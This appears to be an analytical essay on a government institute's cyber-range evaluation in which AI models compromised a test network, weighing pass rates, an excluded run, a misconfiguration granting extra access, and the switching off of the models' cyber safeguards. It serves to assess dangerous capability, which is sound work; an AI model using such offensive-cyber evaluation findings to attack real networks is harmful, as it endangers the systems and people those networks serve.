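GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an infrastructure problem, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as unrelated. Excluding the run is right if the problem had nothing to do with how the run was going. Counting it as a failure would lower the 95% lower limit on the model's success rate from 76% to 66%. With that run excluded, the two newer models both have 100% pass rates, so pass rates can't separate them, but GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper.

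Random false acceptances can't plausibly explain 12 successes out of 12. Even if the harness wrongly accepted half of all failed attacks, the chance of it accepting 12 failures in a row would be about one in 4,000. A fault that affects every run could explain such a result, and AISI's test had one. A setup error, which Constantin calls a misconfiguration, gave the models extra access at the start.

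The verdicts are still true, because the models did compromise the network. But the error weakens the second premise, that the model did all of the work itself. How much weaker it is depends on how many of the successful runs, if any, used the extra access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed every time, the access alone was not enough, and the comparison between the models would still hold even if the newer models' success rates were too high.

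AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and warns that the results don't reflect public use. Switching them off suits a test of what the models can do, and would be a flaw only in a test of how much harm the public versions allow.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and AISI said the results support that rating for both models. The setup error probably makes the result look somewhat stronger than it should. This makes a false alarm more likely, which is the safer mistake if a miss would do more harm. Only a large effect from the error would bring the probability of a dangerous capability below 10%. The results are weaker evidence for an exact success rate against a network like this one. A rerun with the intended access would show how much the error helped. At a median of $168 in model usage per run, it would cost little compared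 with the five months AISI spent on the range.
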